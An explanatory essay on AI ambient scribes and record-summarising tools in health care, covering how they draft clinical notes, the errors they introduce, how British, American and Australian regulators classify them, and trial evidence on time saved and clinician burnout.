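# How administrative AI tools come to influence clinical judgment in health care

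## How AI tools turn a consultation into a medical record

An ambient scribe is software that records a conversation between a clinician and a patient and drafts the clinical note from it. British documents call it ambient voice technology, or AVT. Older dictation software required the clinician to speak the finished note, whereas an ambient scribe produces a draft soon after the conversation ends for the clinician to correct and sign. Health services buy these products, along with related tools that write letters and summarise records, to cut paperwork, on the understanding that clinicians remain responsible for diagnosis and treatment. People disagree about whether that understanding holds, and much of the disagreement is about what the software does between the conversation and the signature.

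US hospitals have adopted ambient documentation quickly. In a 2025 national survey of 2,203 hospitals, 73% reported using it, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026). A year earlier, only 32% of hospitals had used generative AI (software that produces new text) for any purpose. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) uses a supplier's customer data instead of survey answers. It puts adoption at 62.6% in June 2025 among hospitals that use the record system made by Epic, the largest American supplier. That figure includes hospitals still installing a tool.

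Hospital figures probably overstate daily use, since a hospital can answer yes when only some of its doctors have the software. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 28% of doctors said they used AI for visit notes, charts or billing codes. British figures are less settled. In *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care*, Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues (2026) found that 40% of 598 general practitioners (GPs) currently used AI scribes, on average in 60% of their consultations. *Ambient AI in primary care* reports that 14% of 1,003 GPs used them in August 2025. Both surveys were online, and weighting raised the higher figure only to 43%, so the gap remains unexplained.

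### What a clinical note is for

A medical note has several readers. The Medical Defence Union, a British organisation that supports doctors facing complaints and claims, lists three purposes in *Effective record keeping*: to remind the writer what happened, to inform colleagues who see the patient next, and to supply evidence if anyone questions the care. *Re-Centering Clinical Documentation in the Age of AI Scribes* (Chen, Leung and Bajra, 2026) includes billing as well as the legal purpose, and counts patients among the readers because many can now open their own notes.

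The purposes of a medical record compete. An insurer wants proof that each billable service took place. A colleague covering at night wants the two lines that explain what the last doctor was worried about, and a note long enough to satisfy the insurer can bury them. This problem is older than AI. A 2019 systematic review cited by Chen and colleagues suggested that electronic notes often fail to convey how the clinician understands the patient's situation.

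Writing the note is also part of working out what is wrong with the patient. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026), in *AI Scribes*, describe the note as "a cognitive artifact that supports clinical reasoning", because a clinician who summarises has to decide what matters and test one explanation against another. A clinician interviewed for *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting* reported sometimes having an idea about a patient while writing that had not come up during the consultation. Shafazand, Bowers and Jayaraman (2026), in *The Promise of Ambient AI Technology in Medical Education*, make the same point about trainees, for whom writing up a patient is practice in building a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. One affiliation on their paper is Suki, a company that sells scribes and so has little reason to exaggerate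 what trainees lose by using them. This evidence is all testimony and educational theory, and Shafazand and colleagues found no published study of how scribes affect medical students' early reasoning skills.

Many notes follow the SOAP format, which the American physician Lawrence Weed introduced in 1968. *Subjective* holds the history the patient reports. *Objective* holds examination findings, measurements and test results. *Assessment* gives the clinician's interpretation, including any diagnosis, and *Plan* sets out what happens next. The heading changes how a later reader interprets the same words. For example, "no swelling" means that a clinician looked if it appears under Objective, but only that the patient has not noticed any if it appears under Subjective.

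### From sound to signed note

*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026), a review for clinicians, describes the scribe as a chain in which each stage works on the output of the previous one and none has access to the consultation itself. Most commercial scribes are proprietary, so it is hard to inspect how they work. One exception is the scribe that Included Health, an American telehealth company, built for its own clinicians. *A Custom-Built Ambient Scribe Reduces Cognitive Load and Documentation Burden* (Morse, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) describes it in some detail.

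First, a microphone, usually in a phone or laptop, picks up the consultation, and the device converts the sound into numbers by measuring it thousands of times a second. Somebody has already chosen where to put the device and when to start recording, and the maker has chosen how much to clean up the sound. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* advises buyers to ask whether a product filters out noise and cuts interruptions or long silences. The microphone misses anything silent, so if a patient points to the breastbone or winces when the doctor presses on the abdomen, the note will include it only if somebody says so aloud or the clinician types it in afterwards. In *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, an evaluation in England, clinicians described voicing their observations more explicitly so that the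 system would capture them. Some thought this improved the consultation, while others found it disrupted how they talked to patients.

Speech recognition then converts the signal into a transcript. A stretch of sound often fits more than one sequence of words, particularly when people mumble or talk over each other, and the software picks a likely one. Morse and colleagues compared machine transcripts of 32 mock consultations with human ones and found that about 26% of words were wrong. When they gave the software 200 medical terms in advance, the figure fell to 21%. Many such errors are trivial, but *Beyond WER* (2026) criticizes this kind of score for giving every wrong word the same weight. Mara Gordon, a family doctor in New Jersey, says in NPR's *I'm a human doctor with human intelligence* (2026) that scribes are known to confuse "I do" with "I do not", which matters if the next words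 are "have chest pain". The transcript also loses tone, hesitation and the other readings that the software rejected. Kuhn cites research on home visits in which speech recognition performed worse for Black patients than for White ones.

The software must also work out who said what, a task engineers call diarisation. It groups stretches of speech by voice and gives each voice a role, such as clinician, patient or relative. If it assigns the wrong role, the meaning can change even when every word is correct. A doctor's question can become the patient's statement, or a daughter's account of her own illness can enter her father's history. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) points to a worse case, in which a symptom the patient reported is recorded as something the clinician found. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025), an analysis of comments that clinicians sent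 from inside a scribe app, wrong attribution accounted for 9.5% of the safety-related feedback.

Next, a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, turns the labelled transcript into clinical prose. It builds the text by repeatedly adding a likely continuation, based on the transcript, its instructions and patterns in the text it was trained on. This step leaves out most of the conversation. The model's training and the maker's instructions, rather than anyone in the room, determine which parts of a ten-minute conversation are kept as clinically relevant. Two kinds of error have standard names. An omission is a clinically relevant fact from the conversation that is missing from the text, and a hallucination is a statement that nothing in the conversation supports. Other changes are harder to classify, such as a "maybe" that becomes a diagnosis. In her NPR column, Gordon recalls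 a patient with metastatic cancer who, after many conversations, still did not accept that he had cancer. The scribe's note recorded that he had been misdiagnosed.

The model writes to a template whose headings somebody has chosen. *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (2026), a paper on small language models for clinical notes, reproduces instructions that allow diagnoses only under Assessment, keep tests already done out of Plan, and forbid padding a section with stock phrases such as "patient education provided". Included Health's scribe writes the history, the earlier visits and measurements, and the assessment and plan in separate parallel runs, each followed by a checking run. It leaves the examination section to the clinician. This seems wise, because models tend to write something under an empty heading. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026)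 ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, and two of the products wrote a physical examination into notes of telephone calls. A template also discards the order of the conversation, so the note doesn't show that a symptom came up only on the patient's way out, or only when the doctor asked twice.

The clinician then has to read, correct and sign the draft note. In this step, called clinician review, a person takes responsibility for the text, and NHS England wants it to happen before anyone acts on the output. The clinician chooses how closely to read the draft and what to check it against. Some products let clinicians look back at the transcript, but Included Health does not keep transcripts, so anyone who later doubts one of its notes can rely only on memory. Kuhn warns that a fluent draft may discourage scrutiny, and that omissions are hard to spot because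 nothing in the text marks them. Morse and colleagues found that drafts of the history were on average only 4% longer than the versions clinicians signed, and very close to them in meaning. They conclude that clinicians mostly trim for length, but the results would look the same if clinicians barely read the drafts.

After the clinician signs the note, the text enters the electronic record automatically or by copy and paste. It sometimes includes clinical codes, which are standard labels for diagnoses and procedures that computers can search and count. NHS England also tells buyers to find out whether a product lets the clinician approve each code and each destination. The next reader sees a note under a clinician's name, and many systems delete the recording after a set period.

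### Tools that work from the record

Other administrative tools start from text already on file. A record summary is an AI-written digest of a patient's record, which a clinician reads before or during care. Other tools draft referral letters, replies to patients' online messages, and discharge summaries, which explain what happened during a hospital stay. Some suggest billing codes based on the chart. In the survey that Richwine and colleagues analysed, 45% of hospitals used AI to suggest billing codes, 42% for messages to patients, 34% for discharge summaries, and 33% to summarise charts for handovers between nurses. These tools select and rewrite information as scribes do, and their source material increasingly includes notes that a scribe drafted. Eileen Kim, a specialist in clinical informatics at the University of California San Diego, told NPR that errors spread when an overworked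 doctor signs a faulty note and a second AI tool reads it.

### One consultation, two notes

An invented example shows how a small error could make the record misleading. A man of 58 sees his GP about a sore right knee. "It's the stairs that do it," he says. "I get a bit tight across the chest by the top, but that's just me being unfit. And the knee's stiff first thing." The GP bends the knee and says, "Bit of grating, no swelling. Probably wear and tear. I'll start you on naproxen, 500 twice a day." After a pause, the GP adds, "Actually, no, leave that. Does the tightness go off when you stop?" The patient says, "Yeah, after a minute." The GP replies, "Then no naproxen until I know what that is. Paracetamol for the knee, and I want an ECG this week."

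Naproxen is an anti-inflammatory painkiller that doctors use with caution in people who may have heart disease. An ECG is a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. Here are two notes that a scribe might draft.

| Section | Faithful note | Misleading note |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Right knee pain, worse on stairs, stiff in the morning. Also tightness across the chest on climbing stairs, gone after a minute's rest. Patient puts this down to being unfit. | Right knee pain, worse on stairs, with morning stiffness. Reports poor fitness and difficulty with stairs. |
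| Objective | Crepitus (grating) on bending right knee. No swelling. | Crepitus on bending right knee. No swelling. |
| Assessment | Knee pain, probably osteoarthritis. Chest tightness on exertion, cause not known. | Probable osteoarthritis of right knee. |
| Plan | Paracetamol. ECG this week. Naproxen considered but not started until cause of chest tightness is clear. | Naproxen 500 mg twice daily. Paracetamol. ECG this week. |

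The misleading note reads at least as well as the faithful one, and nearly every phrase in it comes from something somebody said. The patient did call himself unfit, and the GP did prescribe naproxen, though she or he reversed that within seconds. But the note replaces the symptom with the patient's own explanation of it and omits the reason for the ECG, so whoever books the test has no cause to hurry. A GP who reads the draft straight afterwards will probably catch the naproxen, which is plainly wrong, but the missing tightness is easier to overlook. Even the faithful note contains choices. It uses the phrase "on exertion", which the GP never said and which will make a doctor think of angina.

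Fox and colleagues describe a real case similar to the naproxen error, in which a clinician explicitly retracted a treatment during a consultation and two of the three scribes recorded it as given. This single consultation shows that the error happens, but not how often. Kuhn also lists retaining a corrected statement among the faults a reviewer should expect, and advises clinicians to announce corrections aloud and restate the final version.

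### Three routes of drift

Drift is the process by which a tool bought for paperwork comes to influence diagnosis or treatment. It can happen through what the tool writes, how much people rely on it, and functions the product gains later.

Other clinicians act on what the tool writes in the record. Suppose the man with the sore knee returns a month later and sees a different GP, who opens the misleading note. It describes a patient with arthritis who takes naproxen and has no chest symptoms. Even a careful GP who is sceptical of computers will start with the wrong information, because the note is all they have to go on.

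Clinicians who rely on an AI tool can show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. They may then act on the machine's errors or miss what it leaves out. Chen and colleagues name this bias as a risk for clinicians who read AI drafts passively, and researchers have tested for it in experiments. Over time, clinicians who no longer write their notes may also stop doing the thinking that went with the writing. A few users in the English evaluation found that the automated summaries, unlike their own notes, did not bring the patient back to mind. Leung, Coristine and Benis (2025), in *AI Scribes in Health Care*, cite an earlier forecast that documentation will move from human-led systems, through a mixed stage, to systems that consult a person only about exceptions. They place health care in the mixed stage. In the last stage, clinicians would no longer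 review every note.

Added functions can change how a scribe is regulated, because regulation depends on a product's intended purpose, the use that its manufacturer claims for it in labelling, instructions and promotional material. A product with a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment, is a medical device and falls under device law, though whether scribes qualify is disputed. Clinical decision support, meaning software that informs or recommends a decision about a patient's diagnosis or care, is easy to add to any scribe built on a general language model. NHS England already lists suggesting actions, such as referrals, among the things ambient scribes may do, and warns that these products can acquire new functions unintentionally or through instructions that a user types in. In the survey by Derksen and colleagues, 216 GPs who were using scribes described what they did with them,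 and 20 reported help with clinical decisions beyond the intended use, including interpreting symptoms, suggesting possible diagnoses and cross-checking treatment plans. Only about a quarter of current users had a scribe that their practice had commissioned, and the most common reason for choosing a scribe was a colleague's recommendation.

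## The view that note-drafting is administrative if a clinician checks it

Device regulators in Britain and Australia treat a scribe that only records and summarises as office software. Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set out this position in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, guidance dated 29 July 2026. On this view, a draft note is administrative as long as the scribe's maker does not intend it to add clinical suggestions and a clinician checks the note. Supporters can accept that notes affect care. Booking appointments and filing letters also affect care, but that doesn't make the tools used for them medical devices.

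The case rests partly on what regulators can test. They can read a maker's website, manual and sales slides and try out each function, but they cannot measure in advance how much a given summary will sway a given doctor. Influence comes in degrees, with no natural point at which administrative work becomes clinical. A rule based on influence would also cover two examples the MHRA gives of software that is not a medical device. Software that reproduces a medical textbook may help a doctor reach a diagnosis, but its purpose is to reproduce a text. Software that summarises a meeting of clinical experts may produce something valuable for a treatment decision.

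Doctors were also handing this work to other people long before AI. Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, report that 12 of the 66 clinicians in their trial at the University of Wisconsin's health system had previously used scribes. As the AI tool spread there, the number of clinicians with a virtual scribe, a person who writes the notes remotely, fell from 250 to 35. Human scribes also select and rephrase. A scribe would have put "a bit tight across the chest" into shorter, more medical language too, and the doctor would have signed the note. But a scribe can ask the doctor what she meant, and a careless one spoils the notes of one clinic, whereas a fault in a popular product recurs wherever doctors use it. These differences are a reason to test the software more rigorously than anyone tests a typist, but not obviously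 a reason to call the work clinical.

This view depends mainly on the clinician's signature. The clinician who signs was in the room, has the training to spot a mistake and answers for the note afterwards. If review works, the software puts nothing in the record that she has not adopted as her own. But the argument loses its main support if clinicians sign drafts they have barely read, however carefully the manufacturer labels the software.

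Supporters also argue that device rules would delay tools that clinicians badly want. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), a law firm briefing, reports similar criticism of the US Food and Drug Administration's 2022 guidance on decision support. Critics including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee argued that the agency had added conditions with no basis in the statute, and so held back new products. In Britain the delay would depend on the class of device, because only devices in class IIa or above need a certificate from an outside body. Software that allows "direct diagnosis" falls into class IIa, and most other software falls into class I. If the MHRA decided that every summarising scribe was a device, many would probably fall into class I. Their makers would have to meet the device regulations but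 would not have to wait for a certificate. The argument from delay is therefore weaker in Britain than it sounds, at least under the present rules, which the MHRA is revising.

### What the British guidance allows

Under British law, whether an AI scribe counts as a medical device depends on its intended purpose, as defined by the manufacturer's claims. Using it in a hospital or building it with a particular technology, such as a large language model, is not enough to make it one. The MHRA applies this test to nine hypothetical products.

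| Example | What the product does | Medical device? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transcribes a consultation | No |
| 2 | Summarises a consultation | No |
| 3 | Sorts information from a consultation into structured lists, such as problems or current medicines, and may flag missing data | No |
| 4 | Suggests clinical codes for conditions that somebody named aloud | No |
| 5 | Drafts a discharge summary or letter from the consultation and the existing record | No |
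| 6 | Summarises, with optional "generated insights" that suggest diagnoses, follow-up or treatment | Yes |
| 7 | Does exactly what Example 2 does, but its maker claims that it guides diagnosis | Yes |
| 8 | Saves transcripts without review, decides which tests the patient needs and orders them | Yes |
| 9 | Drafts a report from dictation or conversation and test results, and suggests diagnoses | Yes |

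In the first five examples, a clinician reviews the output, and the maker does not intend the software to add anything that was not already in the conversation or the record. In Example 4, the software may offer the code for osteoarthritis if a GP says "osteoarthritis". If it offered the code for angina because the man with the sore knee mentioned chest tightness, it would fall outside the example, because it would be deducing a diagnosis that nobody named. The two cases look much the same on the screen, however, since a code appears in both and the GP clicks to accept it.

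Example 3 allows software to do more than its description suggests. The product may present "reminders or checks for potentially missing data", which the clinician then accepts or rejects, as long as its maker does not intend it to recommend new information that would affect clinical decisions. A reminder that the date is missing is clerical, but a reminder that nobody has recorded the patient's allergies might stop a doctor prescribing penicillin. If the scribe in the knee consultation had pointed out that the note gave no duration for the chest tightness, the GP would probably have gone back and asked. The MHRA does not list which data may count as missing, so the people who design the template decide what a complete history contains. A supporter can fairly answer that a blank box on a printed form has always prompted doctors in the same way, and that this sort of influence is mostly good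 for patients. But the reminders still influence what the doctor asks, even though the product is classed as administrative.

Examples 2 and 7 are a harder test of the view. The two scribes have the same functions, but the second is a medical device solely because its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes". Such a claim, even in a brochure, could also put the product in a class that requires an outside certificate, because software counts as allowing direct diagnosis if its maker claims that it supports a clinician in diagnostic tasks.

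Treating the two scribes differently makes more sense if device law is partly meant to hold companies to their claims. It looks absurd if the law is meant to separate dangerous software from safe software, because both scribes will omit the same symptoms and invent the same findings at the same rate. A company that sells a scribe as a guide to diagnosis invites doctors to rely on it for diagnosis, and it should have evidence that they can. Its rival has made no such claim, so a doctor who relies on the rival's summary for diagnosis is responsible for that choice. This is a decent defence of Example 7 but a weaker one of Example 2. It assumes that doctors rely on a product roughly as far as its maker invites them to, and a doctor reading a colleague's signed note a month later has not seen the maker's marketing.

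Under the MHRA's guidance, a general disclaimer such as "this product is not for diagnosis" does not help a company that makes or implies medical claims elsewhere, including in a sales presentation. In Example 6, the maker describes its product as a plain summariser, states that it makes no clinical suggestions and puts a warning beside the insights button. The product is still a medical device because it has the button and the sales material mentions it. The MHRA regards warnings as the weakest way to reduce risk and expects makers to design the risk out first. It also tells them to consider what a reasonable user would expect from the product's design and presentation.

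Makers must reassess whether a product has a medical purpose whenever they change it. A scribe sold without a medical purpose can gain one through an update, and device law then applies. This rule is sensible, but the duty falls on the company that gains from the update, and a hospital may not know that anything has changed. Afshar and Baumann describe their scribe as a live tool under the supplier's control, with no notice of updates and no guarantee that it would work in week 15 as it had in week 2. They set up their own checks, comparing measures of documentation every two weeks, which a small general practice is unlikely to do.

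Errors, on the other hand, do not change a product's status. The MHRA says that unintended outputs and misuse by users do not in themselves create a new intended purpose, though it expects makers to reduce the risk of both. The two commercial scribes that added physical examinations to notes of telephone calls, in the comparison by Fox and colleagues, would not become medical devices as a result. The scribes that wrote the faithful and misleading notes about the knee would also fall into the same legal category, because both notes are summaries for a clinician to check.

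If a scribe is not a device, the MHRA leaves responsibility for safe use to the people who deploy it and refers English buyers to NHS England. The MHRA's guidance is not law, and it does not cover Northern Ireland, where European Union device rules apply. Other British bodies have taken different views. NHS England had earlier taken a stricter line on summaries, and the Royal College of Physicians has objected to the MHRA's position.

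### American law and the clinician who reviews

In December 2016, the US Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which removed five kinds of software function from the definition of a device. One of the four reproduced in FDA's *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* (2019) is software for "administrative support of a health care facility", with examples including billing, appointments, admissions, stock control and laboratory workflow. Drafting a clinical note is not among the examples. The list is not exhaustive, but nearly everything on it concerns running an organisation rather than what is wrong with a particular patient.

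The exclusion for electronic patient records fits scribes better. It covers software that stores, transfers, converts or displays the equivalent of a paper chart, provided that health professionals create or review the records and the software belongs to a certified record system. The maker must not intend the function to interpret or analyse records for diagnosis or treatment. A scribe inside a certified record system might qualify, if turning a ten-minute conversation into a page of prose counts as converting a format. A separate phone app fits less well. The other two of these exclusions cover healthy living and the handling of test results. Congress wrote these exclusions years before language models could draft a usable note, so the poor fit is not surprising. A plain scribe may not need an exclusion anyway, because software without a medical purpose is not a device.

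The fifth exclusion concerns clinical decision support, and it goes further than anything in the British guidance. Software escapes the definition of a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. Its maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a diagnostic test or a sensor system.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or a clinical guideline.
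3. It supports a health professional, or gives that professional recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets the professional review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the criteria. It replaced the 2022 version on 6 January 2026 and was reissued with a minor correction on 29 January. None of its examples is an ambient scribe, but several are relevant to scribes. Its examples of devices include software that diagnoses bronchitis from the sound of a cough, which fails the first criterion because it analyses a signal. A scribe also processes sound, but only to recover the words. A scribe that also analysed the patient's voice for breathlessness would probably fail too.

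The third criterion matters more. The FDA lists "patient data reports and summaries" among the functions that meet it and gives discharge papers as an example. The MHRA's Example 5 also leaves drafted discharge summaries unregulated, but because the regulator classes them as paperwork. The FDA seems more candid about what a summary is for. It is willing to class one as support for a decision, and then asks whether the clinician can check the basis for it. For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that makers identify the information their software uses, describe how they developed and validated the software, and have it flag missing or corrupt data. The MHRA's guidance sets no such conditions for administrative products.

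The radiology example shows how much the American approach can allow. A radiologist writes down what a scan shows, and software uses those written findings to draft a summary for the report, including a specific diagnostic recommendation based on clinical guidelines. The radiologist then reviews, revises and finalises the summary. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, confirms that this software meets every criterion except the third, which allows options but not a specific output such as a single diagnosis. Yet where only one option is clinically appropriate, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. It would enforce them if the software read the image itself, or drew its recommendation from sources that could not be verified and validated as well understood and accepted. Lotter, a commentator quoted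 in AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, says that this software would have been regulated under the earlier version of the guidance because it produces a specific diagnostic recommendation.

This appears to be a tool for drafting reports, but it also names a diagnosis. The software in the MHRA's Example 9 also drafts a report and suggests diagnoses, and it is a medical device in Britain, though it shows the clinician little or none of its reasoning. The FDA would similarly decline to enforce its rules against software that uses symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values to reach a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. An American company could therefore add suggested diagnoses to a scribe without facing FDA enforcement, if it met the other conditions, while the same product would be a medical device in Britain.

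This is awkward for the administrative view. If a clinician's review is enough to make even a suggested diagnosis acceptable, nobody needs to argue that notes are paperwork. If it is not enough, it is fair to ask why it is enough for a summary, whose omissions are harder to see. The FDA does recognise the problem. Faruq and Deoras warn that automation bias grows when a decision is urgent, so software for time-critical decisions, such as a sepsis alarm, fails the fourth criterion. This does not protect a doctor who is forty minutes behind in an ordinary clinic, because her decisions are rushed but not urgent in the FDA's sense.

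The American test applies to each function separately. In *Step 2* of an online tool for software makers, the FDA tells companies whose product has another function to start again and classify that one too. A single scribe can therefore contain an unregulated drafting function and a diagnostic function that the FDA regulates. The FDA revisited the subject in a discussion paper in August 2026.

### Australia's narrower account of a letter

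Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) follows the British approach closely, in places word for word. A scribe that records, transcribes and summarises is not a medical device if it adds no clinical content beyond what the health professional stated. A scribe that suggests diagnoses, treatments or investigations is likely to be a device. The TGA also takes marketing claims into account, and a disclaimer does not negate them. If an update gives the product a therapeutic use, the supplier must remove the function, show that the product qualifies for an exemption for decision support, or stop selling it until it is on the national register. The TGA has already taken action over features that suppliers added to scribes.

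Like the MHRA, Australia's TGA accepts that a scribe may pull information from the patient's record into a discharge summary or letter, but it adds the condition that the product "does not determine what is relevant" from that record and does not assign significance to any of the information. This is demanding because a patient of 70 may have decades of entries on file, and a referral letter has room for perhaps a dozen facts, which someone or something has to choose. The condition is easy to meet if the clinician chooses them or a fixed template always takes the current medicines and allergies. But a language model that reads the record and picks the facts has determined what is relevant, even if its maker describes the process differently.

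A table elsewhere on the same page draws the line differently. It treats selecting and prioritising information from the record as a device function when the purpose is to generate suggestions about diagnosis or treatment. Under that wording, a model could freely choose the dozen facts as long as it made no such suggestions. The TGA has not reconciled the two versions, and a supplier could reasonably read the rule either way. Still, the Australian wording identifies selection as the difficult step, whereas the British example allows software to retrieve information from the record and does not address how it chooses that information.

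### What the tools save clinicians

Two randomised trials published in *NEJM AI* in late 2025 give the best estimates of what clinicians would lose if AI scribes were delayed. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) assigned 238 outpatient doctors from 14 specialties to one of two scribes, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to their usual methods. The trial ran for two months from November 2024, and the researchers used computer logs to measure how long each doctor spent writing notes.

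Nabla cut time per note by 9.5% compared with usual care, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.8% to 17.2%. DAX cut it by 1.7%, which chance could easily explain. The absolute savings were small. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, doctors with Nabla went from 4 minutes 30 seconds per note to 3 minutes 49 seconds, which is 41 seconds faster, but doctors with no scribe also got 18 seconds faster. The difference of 23 seconds adds up to less than eight minutes over 20 notes. But doctors used the software in only about a third of their visits, so the averages may understate the savings for someone who uses it regularly.

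The effects on well-being were more consistent. On a 50-point questionnaire about burnout and working conditions, both groups with scribes improved by nearly three points more than the comparison group. On a 400-point scale, their ratings of task load fell by 40 points with DAX and 32 with Nabla, although the Nabla result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Lukac and colleagues treat these as secondary findings that need confirmation in larger trials. The doctors also knew whether they had a scribe, which may have influenced their answers. DAX saved almost no time yet relieved doctors about as much as Nabla did, so the relief seems to come from something other than saved time. It may come from not having to compose the note, which is the effort that people on the other side of this argument think worth keeping.

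The Wisconsin trial had similar results. Afshar and Baumann enrolled 66 clinicians, 48 of them doctors, and gave them a scribe made by the company Abridge. 2 Minute Medicine's *Ambient artificial intelligence effectively reduced work exhaustion among healthcare providers* describes how clinicians were randomly assigned to three six-week waves, so that those still waiting for the software served as a comparison. After the researchers excluded a few extreme values, the data showed that time in notes fell by about 20 minutes per eight-hour day. Work outside working hours fell by about 11 minutes, but that result was no longer statistically significant without the outliers. The share of clinicians with high work exhaustion dropped from 56% to 35%. The share with high professional fulfilment rose from 26% to 42%, but Consultant360, a medical news site, quotes the researchers' conclusion that fulfilment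 did not increase significantly. These results come only from clinicians who were willing to use the software.

Studies without random assignment mostly find modest savings. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* describes a comparison of more than 1,800 scribe users with 6,770 other clinicians at the same American institutions. At most of the sites, clinicians had chosen whether to have a scribe. Rebecca Mishuris, Mass General Brigham's chief health information officer, says that the time saved is unlikely to account fully for changes in burnout, which fits the DAX result. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a pilot in one medical group, heavy users saved 13.6 minutes a day on notes as measured by computer, while most participants believed that they were saving hours a week outside clinic. Surveys in which clinicians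 estimate their own savings may therefore be unreliable. Symptoms of burnout did not change significantly in the pilot.

Reviews that pool the studies are cautious. The introduction to *Beyond Time Saved* cites a pooled reduction in documentation workload of 0.71 standard deviations across 14 studies, a fairly large effect, but adds that results varied widely and the studies were generally weak. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* estimates a reduction in documentation time of 0.24 standard deviations, with an interval wide enough to include a substantial increase. It also notes that two products, Abridge and DAX, dominate the research.

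Patient Safety Learning's *Effects of an ambient AI scribe used to document patient encounters* (September 2026) reports that the scribe reduced the burden of documentation in hospitals. This before-and-after study covered several sites and professions, but it cannot separate the software's effect from the effects of other changes between the two periods. That limitation matters because the UCLA comparison group got faster without a scribe.

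Patients also seem to benefit, or at least not to mind. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, 2026) used five trained observers instead of computer logs to time nine clinicians at a Singapore hospital over 169 consultations, with and without a scribe built in-house. Documentation took 4.5 minutes with the scribe and 5.3 without. Clinicians made eye contact with the patient for 77% of the consultation with the scribe, compared with 70% without. Neither the length of the consultation nor the total time per patient changed significantly, so clinicians seem to have used the time saved to attend to the patient. Of 39 patients surveyed, 27 agreed that the doctor had focused on them more, and none felt uncomfortable with the technology.

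In interviews with the Wisconsin researchers, patients similarly described more attentive clinicians, clearer explanations and more readable notes. But the team sent 856 invitations to find 20 people to interview, and patients who dislike having a microphone in the room may be less likely to answer. Only 22 patients declined in the trial itself, and fewer than 10% declined at UCLA.

These benefits are real, but a rule that delayed them would deprive most clinicians of only a few saved minutes a day and some relief from strain. That loss does not settle how much the software should be checked before it goes on sale. The trials also recorded what the software got wrong. In Wisconsin, a language model scored 7,966 notes and gave them 4.44 for accuracy and 4.57 for thoroughness, but only 3.97 for drawing information together, the task closest to clinical reasoning. These scores are reassuring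 only if one AI model is good at detecting what another has left out.

Lukac and colleagues asked doctors at UCLA how often they found clinically significant inaccuracies in the draft notes. The average answer was close to "occasionally" for both products, at 2.7 and 2.8 on a five-point scale. Omissions and wrong pronouns were the most common errors, according to UCLA Health, and doctors reported one mild safety event. John Mafi, the senior researcher, concluded that the technology needs "active physician oversight, not passive acceptance". This fits the administrative view, since the doctors found errors and presumably corrected them. But doctors could report only the errors they noticed, so the survey leaves out any that got past their review.

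## The view that summarising a patient's story is a clinical judgment

The software selects what a draft contains before a doctor reviews it. Critics of the administrative view think this selection is clinical work. Within days of the MHRA's guidance in July 2026, the Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* described ambient scribes as "inference machines", which apply automated judgments about relevance, significance and meaning. The BMJ's news report on the guidance, *AI Scribes*, reported that doctors and patient advocates were dismayed that safety would depend on clinicians judging the accuracy of products they had no training to assess.

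The college does not number its premises, but the case comes to roughly this:

1. A summary leaves out most of a conversation, so whoever or whatever writes it has to select what is relevant.
2. What is relevant depends on which diagnoses are in play.
3. Later readers act on what the note contains.
4. So the writer of the summary, human or software, takes part in the clinical judgment.

### Relevant to what?

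Nobody disputes the first premise for summaries. NHS England tells buyers to ask whether a product lifts its summary directly from the transcript or combines information into new text, and either kind leaves things out. The premise is harder to establish for a bare transcript. Experts cited by the BMJ object that scribes use lossy compression, which discards sound treated as inessential before transcription begins. That could lose a sigh or a mumbled word. But a filter that removes quiet sounds removes them whatever illness the patient has, so this is a problem with how the software processes sound and doesn't show that it makes medical choices.

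The argument depends mostly on its second premise. In the invented consultation about the sore knee, "a bit tight across the chest" is a remark about fitness if the patient's only problem is arthritis, but it is the most important thing he says if he might have angina. The same applies to signs a doctor looks for and does not find. "No swelling" belongs in the note because a swollen knee would suggest inflammation or injury, and someone who didn't know that would have no reason to write it down.

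However, much of a note does not depend on any diagnosis. Most notes list current medicines, allergies and smoking by convention, and this information could be collected on a paper form. The premise is therefore much stronger for the patient's history and the assessment than for these lists.

A sceptic could also point out that a language model has no diagnosis in mind. It may keep the chest tightness only because the notes in its training data tended to mention chest symptoms. Ursin and Salloch (2026) answer this in *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents*. They call scribes epistemic agents, meaning things that take part in producing knowledge, because scribes structure, select and word the information behind later decisions. They accept that the software lacks intentions and is not an agent in the full philosophical sense, and they locate its agency partly in the people who designed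 it and the clinics that use it.

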